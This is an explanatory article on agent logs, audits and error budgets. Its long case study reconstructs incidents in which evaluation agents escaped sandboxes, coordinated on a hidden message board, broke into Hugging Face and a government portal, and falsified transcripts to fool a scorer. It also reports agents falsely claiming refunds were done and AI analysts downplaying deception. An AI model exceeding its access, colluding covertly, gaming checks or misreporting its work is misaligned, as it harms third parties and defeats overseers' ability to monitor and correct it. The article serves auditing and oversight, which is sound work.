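# Logging agent actions and error budgets for auditing AI system behaviour

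## What agent logs, audits and error budgets are

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. The tools may query a database, run code, send a message or move money, so an agent's mistakes can change things well outside the conversation. Organisations that run agents therefore keep logs, which are stored, time-ordered records of events from the agent's own software and the systems it touches. In an audit, people examine these records afterwards to establish what happened and whether the agent kept to its rules. An error budget, an idea from running large online services, sets in advance how many failures an organisation will accept over a period, usually with an agreed consequence for exceeding that number. Record-keeping for agents became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the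 AI company Hugging Face.

### One refund in two records

A hypothetical online shop lets an agent handle refunds, using a procedure similar to the one in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) for a simulated support desk. The agent must identify the customer, find the order, read the refund policy for that item, and check eligibility. If the order qualifies, the agent must refund exactly the authorised sum; otherwise, it must hand the case to a person. Its reply to the customer may claim only what the evidence supports.

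Suppose a customer writes to an AI agent that she wants to return an $80 lamp. Her message is an observation, which is anything the agent receives, such as a message, a file or the result of a tool call. An action is anything the agent does in response, such as calling a tool, running a command or sending a message.

| Agent's action | Observation that follows | Entry in the payment system's log |
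|---|---|---|
| Looks up the customer | Name and email match the account | None |
| Looks up the order | Lamp, $80, delivered nine days ago, paid by card | None |
| Reads the refund policy | Returns within 30 days, $8 restocking fee | None |
| Checks eligibility | Eligible for $72 | None |
| Issues a refund of $72 | Accepted, with a reference number | $72 to the customer's card, requested by the account "refund-agent", accepted |
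| Replies that $72 is on its way | None: the run ends | None |
| None | None | Two days later: the bank rejects the transfer because the card account has closed |

The record of one agent run is called a transcript, a trace or a trajectory. Here it consists of the first two columns, the customer's opening message and any reasoning the agent wrote down. In its guidance on testing agents, the AI company Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. In the lamp case, the transcript ends before the bank's rejection, and the payment log contains nothing about eligibility.

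The two records can contradict each other. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service runs in airline, retail and telecom, with models from eight families. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's closing message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, that had never taken place. That is about 6% of all runs and 36% of failures. The share was 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Advani classified the messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The models date from around the start of 2026, so the rates may have changed since. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to customers by phone, also notes that a conversation can sound successful when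 the requested change was never made, was made to the wrong card, or was rejected by the backend system.

Inspecting the billing system rather than the chat, as the software company Salesforce advises, shows whether a refund happened but not whether the agent followed the proper procedure. The refund tool in Mohammadi's support desk will pay out on an order whose eligibility the agent never checked, as a real payment service would. If the amount is right, the payment entry is the same as for a proper refund, and only the transcript shows that the agent skipped the check. Such cases may be common. Cao and colleagues, whose results Advani reports, found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that a similar benchmark had scored as successes.

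Auditors can usually rerun ordinary software on the same input and see the same behaviour, but an agent's steps vary between runs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on refunds, transfers and similar office work. Its business rules are fixed, but an agent may still succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because its choices and the simulated customer's answers differ each time. Retries can also cause errors. Conventional systems recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's model writes the request afresh, so the key may not match and the shop may pay twice. An action can also pass every technical test and still be wrong, such as a refund request with a valid amount and valid credentials for an order that belongs to somebody else.

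These problems get worse as logs get longer. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to their original errors and found that the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, while the visible symptom came much later. In 68 of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of those. An AI model did the tracing, and nobody checked whether people would agree with its results, so the figures may be inexact. Wang and colleagues also left out seven transcripts of more than 200,000 characters, reasoning that no person or model reads that much in one pass, but auditors of a real incident may have to examine transcripts that long.

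### Blocking, detecting and auditing

The shop can use its records to block a bad refund before it goes out, to detect one soon afterwards, or to audit the agent's conduct months later. Enforcement means acting on a rule by blocking, pausing, reversing or penalising an action.

A pre-execution check is a test that software applies to a proposed action before it takes effect. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example from a simulated retail desk, where refunds must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent proposed a return that broke this rule. The check blocked the proposal and sent the reason back to the agent, which corrected the request and finished the task. The software caught the error by comparing the proposal with a running ledger of facts from the agent's earlier lookups. Blocking an action therefore requires a record, just as auditing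 does, though the record may be only seconds old.

Detection can examine a finished run, but by then the money has already moved. A monitor, which may be a set of fixed rules or another AI model, checks the transcript and the payment log within minutes or hours and raises an alert while the shop can still reverse the payment or pause the agent.

An audit comes later still, often because somebody outside has complained. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a company's agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The auditor must reconstruct the run, compare it with policy and assign responsibility using whatever evidence survives. The auditor cannot recover details that the software never recorded. Nian and colleagues therefore distinguish auditing, the process, from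 auditability, a property that the system must have before anything goes wrong. They also argue that pre-execution checks help auditors, since each check can record the proposed action, the rule it applied and the decision as it runs.

Checks and monitors also make errors. A false alarm is a good action that the check flags as bad, and a miss is a bad action that it fails to flag. Suppose the shop sends every refund above $200 to an employee for approval. If it lowers the limit to $50, the employee will catch more of the wrong refunds but also hold up many more of the right ones. Good and bad refunds overlap in size, so changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

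Mohammadi's experiment shows how lopsided the trade-off between false alarms and misses can become. He took 100 correct refund runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, and asked AI models to identify the faulty ones. A small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct run. A somewhat larger model, which saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply, flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. It could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones when the fault left the reply unchanged. When the same larger model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. The trade-off therefore holds for a given amount of information, and a fuller record can reduce both kinds of error. Even with the full record, the model missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had inserted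 into the final reply.

These results are less reassuring for a working shop, where most refunds are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are faulty. At Mohammadi's rates, the model that reads only the reply would catch about 31 of the faulty refunds and raise about 314 false alarms. The step-by-step version would catch about 43. Its false alarms are harder to predict, because zero in 100 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about 34 false alarms here. The rates come from tests with planted faults and two small models, so a real deployment could do better or worse.

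False alarms also accumulate over a run. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks tool calls before they execute, stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared collection and wrongly held up 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If false alarms occur independently, a refund run with six calls has about a 7% chance of at least one needless interruption, and a run with 100 calls has a 70% chance.

### Four questions to ask of a record

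Whatever an organisation uses a record for, it has to check whether the record covers the relevant events, whether it is intact, who was responsible for the action, and how long the organisation keeps the record.

Coverage is the share of relevant events that the records contain. A log can have many entries and still have poor coverage. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that lists a database call but omits the query and the data that came back, so an auditor learns little beyond the fact that the call happened. They also show that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the shop requires an employee's approval for refunds above $200 and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule. The log should also include failed attempts, because an auditor would judge a $72 refund differently if the agent had first tried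 to send $500 and been refused.

Records have integrity if nobody has altered, deleted or falsified them. A tamper-evident record is designed to make later changes detectable, though it may not prevent them. The shop's transcript is more exposed to tampering than the payment system's log if the agent's own software stores the transcript and the agent can write to that storage. The payment log is on a separate system, and the agent can add to it only by requesting payments.

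A log often shows what was done more clearly than who was responsible. The payment entry for the lamp names the account "refund-agent". Several agents might share that account, or one agent might share it with the employee who stepped in for it. The chain of responsibility may run from the customer through one agent to another, then to an outside supplier's tool, with a human approval somewhere along the way. Nian and colleagues note that software that records actions as they occur tends to capture the last link in this chain more reliably than the rest.

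How long the shop keeps its records matters because complaints arrive late. If it deletes transcripts after 30 days and a customer disputes a refund after 90, the payment log will still show the amount, but the evidence of why the agent chose it will be gone. Keeping everything forever is also a problem, because transcripts are full of names, addresses and purchases, and privacy limits what an organisation may collect and keep.

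### Objectives and error budgets

Even a well-recorded agent will get some refunds wrong, and the shop has to decide how many it can live with. A service level objective, or SLO, is a target for the share of events that must be good over a stated period. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring performance as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. The error budget is what the objective leaves over: one minus the objective, times the number of events. If the shop wants 99% of its refunds to be correct each month and handles 1,000 of them, the budget is

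(1 − 0.99) × 1,000 = 10 wrong refunds.

After four wrong refunds, the shop has six left for the month. The burn rate is how fast failures use up the budget, relative to the speed that would exhaust it exactly at the end of the period. Teams agree in advance on what happens when the budget runs out. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, teams at Google temporarily halt new releases of a service that has used up its budget and work on making it more reliable. The refund shop might instead require an employee to approve every refund until the next month begins.

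A target of 100% would leave no error budget. Google advises against it because each further gain in reliability costs more and users notice it less. That reasoning applies better to slow web pages than to mistaken payments to strangers. A simple error count also gives equal weight to a refund that is a dollar short and one that goes to the wrong person.

The count also depends on what the log records. Google warns that a server's log omits requests that never reached the server. Similarly, the shop's payment log has no entry for a refund that the agent promised but never requested, and a refund made without an eligibility check looks like a good event there. To count properly, the shop has to compare the transcripts with the payment log, probably with an automatic checker. If exactly ten of the 1,000 refunds are wrong and the checker finds all ten, a false-alarm rate of 1% would lead it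 to flag about ten of the 990 correct refunds as well. The shop would then count about 20 errors and conclude that it had used twice its error budget.

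## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion from its records

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

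Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to earn a passing score, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents reached the internet through the package store, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed, and broke into the company's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. They took more credentials, private source code and some private data.

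Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team each reconstructed the intrusion from different records. Their accounts agree on the main events but differ on the agents' motive and whether the agents managed to falsify any of the evidence.

### Hugging Face's logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a system that uses AI to sort security alerts had connected several suspicious signals. Staff then gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents drew up a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company reports that this took hours instead of the usual days.

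Hugging Face staff first sent the log to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

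The company published a fuller timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Much of the evidence came from a code sandbox rented by a customer of another company, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. While shutting the intrusion down, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and matched them with logs from its own platform. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, and AI models deciphered most of them.

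The sandbox logs contained the commands that agents had issued, and the platform logs contained evidence of what Hugging Face's machines had done. Matching them served the same purpose as comparing a refund agent's transcript with the payment system's log. The count of 17,600 includes only actions that the company could recover, so the true total may be higher. If the agents had used a base that Hugging Face could not reach, the company would have had only its own platform logs.

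The recovered actions show how little time Hugging Face had to respond. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. About 44% of the actions fell on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

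Even this detailed record did not show who operated the agents. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could describe the agents' route through its systems, but it did not know which model had powered them or whether that model was commercial or free to download.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI could examine logs from its network and package store, transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and files that agents had left in an outside storage account. It published its technical report on 26 August, after hiring the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the main findings.

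The report's table of events begins on 20 April, almost three months before the break-in, when an agent first wrote a file to the package store. On 12 May, during a training run, another agent could not find a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and replied. By late May, agents were using the store to reach the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over it. The Hugging Face timeline starts on 9 July, so it could not have included any of these events.

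The longer record also helps explain why the board came back. OpenAI rebuilt the package store on 6 July, which erased the messages, but agents had created a new board by the afternoon of 8 July. OpenAI notes that it had trained the main model involved while the earlier board existed. It also reviewed the reasoning in millions of stored runs and found that agents had sometimes learned during training to use improvised channels like this.

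The main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

### The outside team's data

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

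The team worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's reasoning. The copy of the board contained 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The team reassembled these into about 6,000 files and found about 63,000 other messages. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). Wang and colleagues analysed no transcripts close to that length.

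For its first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. It concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

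The search for signs of intrusion had therefore missed most of the intrusion. The team discovered this only because it had the message board as a separate record. An auditor with only the 285 transcripts might have read them all without learning that hundreds of participants were missing.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from the two models between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's address, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. The team sampled another 100 messages:

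| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the author and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author but not the action | 6 |
| Did not find the author | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the board's messages, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of its activity. The transcripts miss some activity because many have gaps. Some end before the agent stopped working, and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's memory of that stretch. One agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. The team used a separate method to estimate that resets had removed 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

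These estimates are imprecise because each rests on only 100 messages. Finding 99 authors out of 100 is compatible with a true share slightly below 95%, and finding 93 exact actions is compatible with one anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

The test also measures coverage only against the board, so it could not detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there. Agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, through other parts of the package store or through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the store. This was consistent with the team's own understanding, but the team did not investigate the figure carefully.

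### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the team that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. This was a serious gap because the team wanted to know which agent had made a discovery first and which agents had then copied it.

To date the transcripts, the team looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for example by checking the date on its computer or receiving a dated reply from a website. It then estimated the times of the actions in between by assuming they were evenly spaced. Many of the clues existed only because agents had gained internet access that OpenAI's sandbox was meant to block.

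OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. The team had found times for ten of them in the transcript, and these were accurate to within seconds. Its estimates for the other ten were accurate to within a few minutes. In a larger test, the team hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours. This test was easier than the real task because known times tend to occur close together.

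The results fit OpenAI's chronology well. Wijk and colleagues say the agent found working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July and ran its first command on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 the next day. OpenAI gives 09:41 and 16:07. The match is not fully independent evidence, because the team took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. But the accounts differ on how many credentials the agent found. The team mentions two working ones, while OpenAI counts 14.

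### Using AI to read the transcripts

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large groups of other agents. The team used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models. Safety filters interfered with the work, as they had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI gave the team a version of the model without them.

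The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which the team found hard to follow and could check only in part. The team caught some errors. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, which the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early AI search for deception missed falsified entries that the team discovered only in later work.

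Some mistakes consistently favoured the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, which the team asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

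GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered some of the attackers. The team did not notice the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. The team thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

Even simple counts depended on how the team worded its instructions. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches had found around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer.

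### Whether the records were intact

About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by agents. That figure is probably too low, because the AI search that produced it missed several cases that the team found by other means. The team looked for more extensive falsification and found none, but acknowledges that a skilful enough attempt might leave no trace in a transcript.

OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI reports that models tried to manipulate the record of their tool calls, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues write that agents had altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the team. The two accounts may describe different logs, or OpenAI may have been describing different attempts. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not raise the discrepancy there.

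The message board may also be unreliable, because agents might have altered it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained administrator's rights over the system that stored it. The team saw agents try to edit or delete messages but did not see any succeed. It thought significant changes unlikely but could not rule them out. Tamper-evident storage might have exposed later edits to the board, but it would not have corrected a transcript entry that was false when the software first stored it.

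The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving their tasks. Their reasoning suggests they wanted to falsify records because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject strings obtained this way. They had come to believe this from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. The team found very little reasoning about deceiving human reviewers.

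From this reasoning, Wijk and colleagues also conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face inferred from the logs available to it that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. However, many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no solution to steal. The team's explanation fits the agents' reasoning better, although it depends heavily on passages that AI analysts selected.

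### The alerts before the breach

OpenAI's staff had learned of serious problems well before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The company's report gives this sequence:

| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board in June |
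| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package store failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator's control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
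| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Responders correctly linked the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package store to post messages to each other. They had the information they needed to question the evaluation, but nothing required them to stop it.

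OpenAI reacted more strongly on 5 July. It took the store offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had used. But it treated the problem mainly as a fault in the store. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, even though responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest runs in the outside team's dataset began.

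From then on, agents described much of what they were doing in their transcripts. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. But at the time, OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research evaluations. An AI search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent did.

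The two companies took several days after the attack to connect their evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' outside storage account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. Both companies had kept useful records, but the connection became clear only when they compared them, nine days after the breach began.

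### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alerts. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor identifying concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If the paged teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

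On 27 June, the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep it running, and they could not have done so because the alert was true. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the scanning as severe enough to page someone. OpenAI's report gives violations of a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert, but the company is still developing the full set of severity levels.

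An hour could pass between the monitor's finding and the pause, in addition to the time the monitor takes to find something. Some of the damage in July took less than an hour. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's internal credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of its servers. Other steps left more time to respond. The agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

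The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive. OpenAI does not publish a false-alarm rate for its monitors, but if a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert in one run out of 1,000, an evaluation with 20,000 agents would produce about 20 false alarms. Staff would have to disprove each one within half an hour or pause the work. The disruption would also depend on whether they paused a single agent or the whole evaluation, which the rule leaves unclear because it refers only to "the relevant activity".

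OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it describes no test of this claim. It did apply auto-review, a check on the actions of its coding agent Codex, to some of the runs and reports promising but preliminary results. Replaying the July transcripts through the new monitors would be useful, but OpenAI would also need to run the monitors on ordinary evaluations to measure how often they raise false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in old runs, so monitors that succeed on the July data might still miss a new kind of incident.

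### Limits on the outside investigation

The outside team could not check OpenAI's claim either, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The agreement covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions.

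The agreed period included the alert of 27 June and the decisions of early July, but the team had almost no data from those days and saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. OpenAI assured the team that this gap contained no critical steps in the incident. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the public account of why staff let the evaluation continue and why they restarted it.

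METR had earlier published a list of questions that an independent investigation of this kind could examine. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled questions on that list, and OpenAI requested the seventh, which asked whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The last two would be hard to answer from stored records alone. The team could not run new experiments on the main model because it had been deactivated and closed to OpenAI's own researchers.

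The team also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so its conclusions depended partly on what data it requested. On 3 August, it sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets but offered to proceed without them if its report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After the tracing test showed how incomplete the transcripts were, OpenAI invited the team back for a third visit to examine a larger set. Without that visit, the report would have been based on less than a third of the activity. The team specified what it would need to verify that the new set was complete, and OpenAI agreed to provide most of it.

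OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The team's private report contained more than 100 direct extracts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the team to publish 30, and the team had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model and part of the method for estimating the effect of resets. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but outside readers cannot verify this.

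The team accepted no payment beyond the free credits, but METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. Wijk and colleagues write that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

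## Unauthorised actions found late in stored logs

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI searched the records of earlier training and evaluation runs to see whether its models had affected anyone else. In August, it found that a model had broken into an Australian government website in June. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had noticed at the time.

Two delays matter when an unauthorised action is found late. The detection delay runs from the action until somebody recognises it as unauthorised, and the notification delay runs from then until the affected organisation hears about it.

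### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. Such tasks train models to answer questions from published statistics. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures and discovered a way into the non-public part of the service. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation.

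Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a detailed chronology based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The table adds dates from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) and Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which both relay reporting by the Guardian. Times are for eastern Australia.

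| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. (18 June in universal time) | The model gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access internally |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and does not mention it |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
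| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber security |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The government makes the incident public |
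| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing |

Press reports, including TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), put the time from access to notice at 84 days. That count runs from the access date in UTC to the notice date in Australia, and the true interval was slightly under 83 days. The difference is trivial here, but auditors who match two organisations' logs must first convert both to the same time zone.

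### What the stored records showed

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said that the model had sent instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and that the portal's server had carried them out. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

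On 28 September, OpenAI published a fuller statement and apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In the version that Gibson reproduces, the model did retrieve credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI may have found more in the 18 days between the two accounts, or it may have used the word "credentials" in two senses. If the later account is right, the email left out information that Services Australia could have used to replace the credentials the model had taken.

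Both accounts agree that the model did not access patient records. OpenAI's conclusion depends on how complete its transcripts are, and many from July had gaps. The portal's own logs could provide an independent check for requests that the server recorded. The government's provisional view was also that the model had accessed no personal information, but its systems had not detected the intrusion in June. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

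### Where the time went

The detection delay was about 54 days, based on TechRadar's discovery date of 11 August. For the first 32 of those days, OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the review. The review then took about three weeks to reach the Medicare run. OpenAI's monitoring at the time did not focus on research runs, which probably helps explain why nobody caught this one sooner.

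The notification delay was about 30 days, most of it by OpenAI's choice. Bot Mutiny reports that the company said it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The discrepancy over credentials supports him, since waiting a month did not produce a final account.

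Nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours, and staff began validating the report only after the weekend. The agency then took until 22 September to contact OpenAI, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI could have avoided some of this delay by telephoning a senior official. But the agency had set up the inbox to receive vulnerability reports, and even checking it once a day would have been slow for a serious one.

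A company that gives early notice of every suspicious log entry also passes on its false alarms, which the recipients have to investigate. Services Australia took four days after opening the email to confirm a real vulnerability.

OpenAI handled a later discovery differently. On 29 September, it found that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June and obtained non-public historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), again citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI told the state government and the Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review.

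| Case | From action to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | About 54 days | About 30 days |
| New South Wales bushfire data | 91 to 120 days, depending on the day in June | About 2 days |

The notification delay fell sharply once OpenAI changed its approach. The detection delay was longer because the review still had to cover a huge store of old records.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had also found unauthorised actions by its models in evaluation runs going back to April. The earliest cases therefore took at least three months to become public, an interval that includes both kinds of delay.

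The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, responded to an incident much faster. Its staff noticed unusual traffic and contained the incident within an hour. Watching live traffic can limit the damage in a way that searching stored logs cannot, but only when the traffic looks unusual. The Medicare model's task was to visit public statistics sites, and it sent its instructions through the portal's public interface. A monitor that checked only which sites the model contacted might not have flagged anything.

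### OpenAI's search of old records

By early October, OpenAI was reviewing runs going back to November 2025. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, which carries a Reuters report, puts the material at roughly 50 petabytes. OpenAI expected the work to take months. The tabled Australian documents describe a review covering "billions" of training and evaluation runs.

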